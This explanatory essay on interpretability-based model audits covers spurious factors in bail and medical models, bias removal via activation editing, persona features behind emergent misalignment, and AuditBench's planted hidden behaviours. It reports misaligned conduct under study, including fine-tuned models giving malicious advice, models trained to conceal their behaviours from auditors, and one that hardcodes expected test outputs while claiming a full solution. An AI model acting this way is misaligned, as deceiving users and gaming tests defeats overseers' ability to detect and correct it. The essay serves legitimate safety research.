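Someone might accept neighbourhood crime as a factor in a bail decision because a dangerous area makes it harder to stay out of trouble before trial. The same person might object if the model was using the neighbourhood to work out a defendant's ethnic group.

An invented example with two cities shows the difference. In each city, half of the defendants belong to group A and half to group B. Four in five defendants from group A live in the north, and four in five from group B live in the south. The table gives the percentage of defendants who breach bail.

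| | Group A, north | Group A, south | Group B, north | Group B, south | Everyone, north | Everyone, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| City 2 | 12% | 18% | 12% | 18% | 12% | 18% |

The last two columns are identical, so a model given the neighbourhood but not the group would learn the same rule in both cities. In City 1, however, people of the same group are equally likely to commit a breach in the north and the south, so the neighbourhood predicts breaches only because it indicates the group. In City 2, the likelihood of a breach differs between neighbourhoods within each group, and knowing the group as well would not improve the prediction.

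A concept audit would report the same factor, with the same direction and size of effect, in both cities. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would need records of each defendant's group, which the developers may have avoided collecting to be fair. City 2 is also open to objections. Group B gets higher average risk scores there because more of its members live in the south, and its higher breach rate may have unjust causes.

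Intuition is a poor substitute for such records. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study, participants agreed least on a few questions, including whether group membership causes a factor, and their answers to that question had no significant effect on what they called fair. They may have rejected neighbourhood safety for other reasons, such as thinking it irrelevant.

### Noticing a factor that nobody has pointed out

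The bail survey listed the factors for people to judge, but in an audit, someone may first have to notice the factor in an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' 50-person test, people often misread saliency maps even though they only had to choose between an object and a caption.

Judging a model's decision factors is harder when people do not know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations were ineffective at revealing unknown spurious signals. They also found that methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to the output sometimes indicated that a model relied on a spurious signal when it did not. An auditor who trusted these methods could therefore approve a bad model or reject a sound one.

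*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect spurious signals that the user does not know about. It argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. A person still has to spot the signal in the explanation and recognise it as a problem.

A competition to find hidden faults in an image classifier tested this with people. The organisers had trained the classifier to give a wrong answer when a picture contained a certain trigger. For example, a fork could make it answer "cicada". Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, describes his team's entry, which used TextCAVs. This method makes a concept vector from a written description instead of example pictures, so an auditor can test a new idea by typing it.

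In the first part of the competition, 100 crowdworkers tried to identify 12 triggers. For each trigger, they saw the five concepts whose effect on the output had increased most compared with a clean model, and chose from eight options. They were right 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 8 per cent for the hardest triggers to 74 per cent for the easiest.

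In the second part, the researchers knew which classes were affected but not what the four triggers were. They looked for odd words in the initial results, then tested related concepts to narrow down the possibilities. They identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

This suggests that people do better when they can ask follow-up questions than when they receive a fixed list. The comparison is unfair, though, because the researchers were experts in their own method and the secret triggers were all everyday objects, which suit TextCAVs. Nicolson thinks the team would probably have missed triggers based on an image's style.

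Nicolson also planted a spurious factor in a set of chest X-rays. He removed patients so that every remaining patient with a partly collapsed lung also had a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. The AUC for this condition is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with it above one without it. A model trained on these images had an AUC of 0.81 on test images with the same bias, but 0.68 on ordinary ones. A model trained on the full data scored 0.73 on the ordinary images, so a test with the same bias would have made the worse model look better.

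TextCAVs revealed the bias. Of the 50 sentences from medical reports that most raised the biased model's output for a collapsed lung, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 of 50 for the ordinary model. An auditor who saw only the ordinary model's list might have suspected a planted bias there too. Both the competition entry and this test relied on a clean model for comparison, which an auditor of a released model usually will not have.

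### Explanations that do not match the user's reasoning

Professionals may judge a model's factors by how closely those factors resemble their own way of reaching a decision. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Each participant assessed 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images, with the ages of those fetuses.

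| Stage | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| With the explanation as well | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The model's estimate clearly helped the participants. Adding the explanation did not significantly change their error, how often they agreed with the model, or their trust in it, but their confidence was slightly and significantly higher with the explanation. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants could have improved by copying its estimates.

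The averages hide large differences between people. With explanations, six participants improved by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four got worse by 0.4 to 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as their experience, predicted who would benefit, but those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants trusted the model less because its explanations did not match how they estimated age themselves. Sonographers normally measure structures such as head circumference, whereas the explanations relied on visual resemblance. One participant, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". But the participant whose performance fell most found them interesting.

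Nicolson's thesis makes the stronger claim that explanations can reduce trust and performance when they do not match the user's reasoning. The published study offers the mismatch only as a hypothesis, which fits the evidence better. The study had ten participants, who all went through the stages in the same order, and it tested only one kind of explanation. To show that the mismatch was the cause, researchers would have to compare explanations that match users' reasoning with ones that do not.

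*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's raised clinicians' trust in an AI system's decisions by an average of 17.5 per cent. Clinicians also trusted the system much more when they agreed with its diagnosis (an average score of 7.55) than when they did not (4.8). Their trust was almost the same whether the system reported high confidence (6.95) or low confidence (6.96).

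A skilled doctor can reasonably trust a system more when it agrees with their own diagnosis. But an auditor with the same habit could approve familiar factors that a model combines badly and reject unfamiliar ones that are medically sound. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, found 11 studies of whether their trust matched the system's competence. Three reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

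### Measuring what an explanation is worth

Trust and confidence can both rise without any improvement in people's decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves a decision. The evaluator first specifies the possible actions, *a*, the possible facts, *s*, and a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for each combination. If *V* is the information available, the best average score anyone could achieve with it is

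*R*(*V*) = E[max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V*]]

In words, an ideal decision-maker works out how likely each fact is in each case, chooses the action with the highest expected score, and averages the results over all cases. Guo and colleagues use this benchmark to define three values:

- The theoretic value is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), where *X* is everything known about the case and ∅ means knowing only how common each fact is. It shows how much there is to gain from looking at individual cases at all.
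- The human-complementary value is *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*), where *A* is the decision people make without the explanation. It shows how much useful information their decisions have not already captured.
- The behavioural value is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it.

Suppose that half of a set of moles are malignant, and that a correct diagnosis scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Giving the same answer every time would score 0.5 on average, and making the best possible use of the photographs would score 0.9. Dermatologists score 0.7 without the explanation, which is also the best score anyone could get from their answers alone, and 0.75 with it. The theoretic value is then 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5), the human-complementary value is 0.2 (0.9 − 0.7) and the behavioural value is 0.05 (0.75 − 0.7). The explanation helped, but it produced only a quarter of the improvement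 that was still possible.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the output, because the explanation is calculated from them. It helps people only because they cannot extract all the information themselves. The proof applies better to a doctor who uses one fixed model than to an auditor who has to find out which of several models produced an output. Two models can give the same output for the same input with different activations, so an explanation based on activations can contain information that is in neither the input nor the output.

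The researchers applied their measure to earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heat maps highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heat maps highlighting random words raised it by 7 points. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanation's content, perhaps closer reading. In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. These explanations contained little information that people's own decisions had not already captured.

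Guo and colleagues also simulated an alignment audit with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one of the two models at random and had it write a continuation. The judge saw the text and the continuation, with or without descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features, and had to decide whether the model was toxic.

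| Features shown | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

With three features, the explanation alone contained nearly all the information an ideal judge could have used, and more features added little. The actual judge gained only 2 percentage points from three features and 4 from five. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in using the explanation.

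However, the judge was Qwen3-14B, a language model, rather than a person. Qwen had also written the feature descriptions, after reading texts that activated the features. A person might misread those descriptions or notice something in them that Qwen missed. People could also differ from one another as much as the ten sonographers did, which a simulation with a single model cannot show. In another experiment with SAE features, people did judge which features were relevant to a task, but they were the researchers themselves.

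Even with human judges, this audit would test whether they could detect toxic training. That question has a known answer, which the measure needs to score each decision. The measure could show whether an explanation helps people discover that a bail program uses school grades. But to score people's opinions on whether the program should use grades, the evaluator would first have to decide which participants in the bail survey were right.

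## Experiments that remove or suppress an unwanted factor

Step 4 of the argument is to stop the model's output from depending on a factor once people agree that the factor is illegitimate. Retraining is one way to do this, but it can introduce new errors, as it did in Cooke and colleagues' chest X-ray model. Researchers have also tried editing a language model's activations directly to keep the unwanted factor from affecting the output.

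### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that detected only gender would have got every label right, and no one could have found the mistake from the training data.

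The classifier worked from the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. It identified the correct profession only 61.9 per cent of the time. If "professor" counts as a guess of "male" and "nurse" as a guess of "female", it identified the correct gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

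They then applied a method they call SHIFT, which works as follows.

1. Use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to express the language model's activations as features, and estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's correct answers on the training set.
2. Inspect the features with the largest effects and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
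4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same training set.

To measure a feature's contribution, they compared the classifier's error before and after setting the feature to zero. The error for a biography is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose *p* is 0.9 normally and 0.6 with the feature at zero. The error then rises from 0.105 to 0.511, so the feature's effect is about 0.41. Repeating this for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between each feature's actual value and zero. Unlike TCAV's derivative, which describes only a tiny step, this estimate covers the whole change.

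This procedure picked out 67 features. To judge each one, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most and looked at the words whose probability changed most when they removed the feature. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They made these judgements without gender labels.

The table shows the results on the balanced set as percentages. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

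| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Without the 55 features judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, after further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Without 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

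Guessing would get gender right 50 per cent of the time, so the edit removed nearly all of the dependence on gender. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well, on average, as choosing them with gender labels. Using single neurons instead of features worked much less well, and the researchers gave up judging neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none.

A little algebra shows which people gained. Let *s* be the accuracy for male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, and let *c* be the accuracy for male nurses and female professors, who do not. The groups are equal in size, so

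profession accuracy = (*s* + *c*) / 2

gender accuracy = (*s* + 1 − *c*) / 2

The second line contains 1 − *c* because classifying a male nurse correctly as a nurse counts as an error when the classifier is scored on gender. Solving the two equations gives *s* = 99.3 and *c* = 24.5 per cent for the original classifier, and *s* = 92.5 and *c* = 84.5 per cent after the edit. The edit made the classifier far more accurate for people who did not fit the pattern and somewhat less accurate for those who did. Further training raised *s* to 95.1 and *c* to 91.1 per cent.

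SHIFT corrected this classifier's dependence on gender, but the test was easy because it involved only two professions and nobody disputes that gender is a bad reason for calling someone a nurse. SHIFT does not require anyone to know the unwanted factor in advance, but these judges knew it because they had designed the dataset around it. The SAEs also did not capture between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the judges could not inspect that remainder. Paulo and Belrose's comparisons suggest that a different SAE might have given the judges different features to assess.

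### When training rewards two aims equally

Marks and colleagues chose a perfect correlation because they were concerned about advanced language models. Training on human feedback rewards answers that people approve of. If people can reliably tell good answers from bad ones in training, "overseer approval" and "desirable behavior" predict the reward equally well.

Suppose developers train a model to summarise short reports, and raters check every summary against its source. The model earns the same reward whether it aims to be accurate or to win the raters' approval, so it may learn either aim. The two aims lead to different summaries only after training, when the model summarises something that raters cannot check, such as a thousand pages of technical records.

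The same ambiguity arose in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues could resolve it by moving the coin in a few of the training levels. Developers of a summarising model would need examples of bad summaries that raters approve of, labelled as bad, and nobody can label them if nobody can detect the errors. SHIFT needs no such examples because it relies on judgements about features.

However, approval would be harder to remove than gender, which the profession classifier had no good use for. A model can use a representation of what its reader wants to give a clearer and more relevant answer, so removing every feature related to approval might make its answers worse. The features alone also may not show whether the model uses them to understand the request or to win approval.

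### An automated judge and larger models

In the original experiment, researchers read all 67 features themselves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced them with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their purpose was to compare SAEs by how well they support this kind of edit. They scored each edit by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

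score = (accuracy after edit − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

For the 2024 classifier without further training, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

For each feature, the judge received five passages that strongly activated it and five words that it promoted, and rated how closely the feature was related to each concept. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the judge's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is moderate agreement about two everyday concepts. The judge often rated related features as unrelated.

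Another version, without a judge, removed the features that most affected a probe for the unwanted factor. It was much faster and gave similar results. But training the probe requires labels for that factor, so this version works only when somebody already knows what to remove.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied SHIFT to the same biographies with two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The figures are again percentages on balanced data.

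| Classifier | 2B, profession | 2B, worst group | 9B, profession | 9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with further training | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |

SHIFT alone lowered gender accuracy to 51.6 and 52.8 per cent, close to chance. Yet profession accuracy improved by only 3.2 and 6.3 percentage points, compared with 26.6 on Pythia-70M. Further training on the edited features largely restored the classifiers' accuracy, so the edit had probably also disturbed information they needed to recognise a profession.

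A simpler method, the concept bottleneck probe, classifies a biography by how well the model's activations match a list of named concepts. It did much better than SHIFT alone on both models, but SHIFT with further training had higher average accuracy. Before that training, an auditor who tested only for gender would have called the edited classifiers a success, even though the smaller model's classifier still misclassified more than half of the biographies in its worst group.

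Yin and colleagues' method finds candidate features by fitting a sparse linear model. This took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 seconds for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting the features, which the faster search leaves largely unchanged.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Some employers already use language models to screen job applicants. Many countries forbid employers to prefer one race or gender, so it is fairly easy to judge whether these factors are legitimate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models treated the same résumé differently when only the applicant's name changed. They used real information technology résumés and names that suggested a Black or White man or woman.

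All the prompts included an instruction to avoid bias. The differences were small in a simple setting, where the model got little beyond the résumé and that instruction. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some prompts, they also instructed the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

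With these details, interview rates differed between races or genders by up to 12 percentage points. Every bias that appeared favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a yes or no answer. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size.

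The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

They then edited the activations of four open models. For each attribute, they took separate examples that differed in race or gender, calculated the average activations of the two groups, and used the difference to find a direction *u* of length 1. They scaled the difference first so that activations with a very wide range would not dominate it. The edit replaces each activation vector *v* with

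*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*. If the averages are 3 and −1, for instance, then *b* is 1. An applicant at 2.5 moves to 1, and so does an applicant at −2, while everything at right angles to *u* stays the same. The model can then no longer distinguish the applicants by their position along this direction. The researchers applied the edit to every word, at every layer.

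The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and below 1 point in most. The directions came from short invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés. They also worked when the researchers left out names and suggested race only through a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, whose students are mostly Black. The college might also signal prestige or region, but a direction based on race probably would not remove those effects.

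In early trials, a simpler edit that set the position along *u* to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving the position to the midpoint did less harm, though the amount of harm varied between models. The table gives their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Points lost | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
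| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 per cent. Karvonen and Marks did not edit the three commercial models. The edit requires access to activations at every layer, which employers do not normally have when they use a commercial model through its provider.

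The experiment shows that developers can greatly reduce a model's dependence on a known factor without making it much less capable, but not that the edited model chooses good employees. For example, a model that accepts any applicant whose résumé lists at least ten programming tools would give the same answer for two résumés that differ only in the name. Its measured bias would be zero even if the people it selected wrote poor software.

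Testing the rule would require evidence of which applicants could do the job, and the experiment had none. Most of its prompts did not include a detailed job description. As with the health-care algorithm, it is still unclear whether the model is selecting for the right thing. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two racial groups and two genders, so they cannot say whether the edited models were biased by other factors, such as age or disability.

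### Features that resemble a character

A model's answers can depend on details it picks up from its input, such as gender, race or a college's name, but they can also change because training has altered its general behavior. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

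In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated why training a model on wrong answers in one subject can make it misaligned in others. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, then asked each copy 44 questions on other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

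Subtle errors in the advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and correct advice on the same subjects caused none. Misalignment also appeared in the reasoning model o3-mini when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers without showing it examples of them.

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features and took the following steps.

1. Measure how strongly each feature is active on the 44 questions before and after the harmful training.
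2. Select the 1,000 features whose activation increased most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and check whether its answers become misaligned.
4. Subtract the direction from a misaligned model's activations, and check whether its answers improve.

Adding or subtracting a direction in this way is called steering. Strong steering can make a model's answers incoherent, so the researchers limited its strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10 per cent. They found ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

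The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, especially those that ask it to play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious or mocking character makes bad car advice more likely, but that character also gives bad advice on other subjects.

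Steering against the toxic persona feature suppressed misaligned answers in the models that had received the harmful training. Together with the opposite result in the original model, this is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. The intervention changes the model's activations but not its weights, so developers would have to apply it whenever the model runs.

No single feature accounted for all the bad advice. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Suppressing only the toxic persona feature might therefore leave some of the bad advice in place. Wang and colleagues also found that some models trained on human-written data gave misaligned and rather garbled answers without much activity in the toxic persona feature, so low activity there does not prove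 that a model is well behaved.

High feature activity can still be informative when a model gives no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. When only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, but none of the answers to those questions counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers had appeared by the time the proportion of bad training answers reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tasks also gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but the feature was more active in it, and it was more deceptive in other tests.

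Ordinary training could also reverse most of the misalignment. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training it on 120 correct health answers instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. By the end of this further training, however, the model given health answers was more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code, so its general behaviour had improved more than its coding.

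An auditor can ask whether a bail decision should depend on school grades, but judging these persona features means asking whether the model should behave like that kind of character. The answer can depend on the request. The sarcasm features, for example, were also active when users asked for sarcasm, which is usually harmless. Deleting the features altogether could do harm, because a model may need to represent cruel characters to summarise a novel or recognise abuse.

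An auditor can also learn more about how a model will behave in new situations from a persona than from a single input factor, because a persona affects answers on many subjects. A persona is still not an objective, however. A model steered towards a toxic character gives harmful answers, but this alone does not show whether the model is pursuing harm or imitating a character who would pursue it, and the two could lead to different behaviour over a long task.

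### Blocking the features during training

Later work found similar features in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) covers four models trained on three harmful datasets. After this training, between 16.67 and 35 per cent of their answers were misaligned. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models. Most features did not change, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. These findings make it less likely that Wang and colleagues' result was specific to GPT-4o or to their SAE.

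If a few features drive the problem, developers might prevent it by stopping training from strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They first found features that could both cause and suppress misalignment when steered. They then trained the model on harmful data while running a frozen copy of the original alongside it, and minimised

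total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × blocking penalty

For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is the square of any increase over its activation in the frozen copy. If the activation is 0.5 in the copy and 0.8 in the model being trained, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If the activation falls to 0.3, there is no penalty. For features that protect against misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

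Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features using bad financial advice and tested them on six kinds of harmful training data. At one high value of λ, misalignment on unrelated questions was on average 93 per cent lower than after training without the penalty, but the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points.

The models' performance on the trained task, which was to give bad advice or write insecure code, also fell by only 4.14 per cent. The researchers wanted to show that they could block the spread of bad behaviour without preventing the model from learning. But this means that a model could pass the test on unrelated questions and still tell people to make ruinous investments, as it was trained to do.

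When the researchers continued the harmful training for longer, misalignment returned even though the penalty was still in place. Their evidence suggests that other features or layers had taken over the role of the blocked features. They tested changes to the method to fix this, but these restored only part of the protection. Training on the harmful examples rewarded bad advice throughout, while the penalty covered only the features the researchers had selected before training.

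## Experiments with planted behaviours, and what an audit that finds nothing shows

The researchers who removed gender from a classifier, or suppressed a toxic persona, already knew there was something to remove. Someone who audits a newly trained model does not know whether it has a hidden problem. If the audit finds nothing, the model may have no such problem, or the auditor may have missed one.

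When misalignment arises naturally, researchers often do not know the truth and struggle to control other influences, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out. They get round this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor who does not know what it is to find it. Because they know the right answer, they can measure how often auditors succeed. Without this detection rate, nobody can tell how reassuring it is when an audit finds nothing.

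### The AuditBench models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for this purpose. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, using a different training method for each copy. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another only praises people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

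In two of the recipes, the model learned its behaviour from 40,000 invented documents describing it. In the other two, it learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess. They confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, because a failed audit means little if the planting did not work.

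The auditor was an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the model being audited and give it general instructions, and in most tests it had one additional tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a language model acting as judge marked any of the guesses correct. The investigator did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

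This test is generous because it allows ten guesses and does not penalise wrong ones. An investigator that listed ten common chatbot faults would sometimes be right by luck.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and invented user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and fixed opening words, with a helper | 51.6% |
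| Chat and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box, and each combines a way of prompting the model with a helper, another language model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at once. In the first method, text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a question. In the second it writes what a user might say, and in the third it continues an answer whose first words someone else has chosen. Without the helper, the three methods did about as well as ordinary chat, partly because the investigator used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

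Petri is an automated auditing program that holds long conversations with a model and scores them for worrying or bizarre behaviour. Its summaries lowered the investigator's overall success rate but helped with some behaviours. For a model that deferred to users who were wrong, the investigator discovered the behaviour in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with Petri. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the numbers were 60 and 37.

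The researchers also tested five white-box tools. Two steered the model, and a third listed features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The fourth was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The fifth was the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into the words they would produce if the computation stopped there.

These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest of the four groups of models, which had learned from documents. They lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations. No tool of any kind beat ordinary chat on that group by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent. Text completion's 58.0 per cent success rate also comes largely from models that had learned from documents,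 and it reached 86.6 per cent on the easiest group.

### Evidence and answers

One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about regulating AI, which appeared when the model discussed specific legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked the model about AI policy until the bias became clear.

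This is a success for an interpretability tool, because the SAE gave the auditor a topic it would otherwise have missed, and that topic led to questions whose answers anyone could check. But the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of the 16 runs when it used either of two black-box tools with a helper, and in 14 when it used activation oracles. An auditor with those tools would have gained little from the SAE.

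In another case, the investigator failed to use good evidence from the SAE. The model had learned to write in the answers that the tests expected when it could not solve a programming problem, and to present the result as a complete solution. Some of the active features concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never gave the model an impossible problem.

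Sheshadri and colleagues found the same gap with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described the planted behaviour, enthusiasm that grew over the course of a conversation, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. The judge in Guo and colleagues' simulated audit had similar trouble using what it was shown.

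Tools can also produce false leads. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on these claims instead of exploring. In runs that used Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone.

None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. The SAE, the activation oracle and the logit lens all read activations from a fixed set of 50 general questions, such as ones about the model's goals. If the behaviour depends on who the user is, those questions may never activate anything related to it. Having the model invent user messages worked much better. This led to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared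 how the model treated staff from different companies.

### One failed search

Suppose an auditor believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a certain kind of hidden behaviour. The auditor searches for it once and finds nothing. How far should the auditor lower the estimate?

If 200 of 2,000 such models have the behaviour, a search that succeeds 35.5 per cent of the time will find it in 71 of them and miss it in 129. Those 129 will pass, and so will all 1,800 clean models if the search never raises a false alarm. So 129 of the 1,929 models that pass, or 6.7 per cent, will have the behaviour.

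In general, if *p* is the probability before the search and *d* is the detection rate, the probability that remains after a failed search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The table applies this to three of the AuditBench success rates, with *p* = 10 per cent.

| Detection rate taken from | *d* | Probability left after one failed search |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
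| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best black-box tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |

Even the best tool cuts the probability by only a little more than half. To lower it from 10 to 1 per cent in one search, an auditor would need a detection rate of about 91 per cent.

Assuming no false alarms is optimistic. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean model. If it accused 20 per cent of clean models, fewer of them would pass, and a failed search at a detection rate of 35.5 per cent would leave an 8.2 per cent probability of a hidden behaviour instead of 6.7 per cent. If it accused clean models as often as it detected real behaviours, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent after a failed search.

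False alarms do less damage when somebody can check them. An auditor who suspects that a model opposes AI regulation can ask it about twenty bills and read the answers. An auditor can't run a test like this for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Searching again

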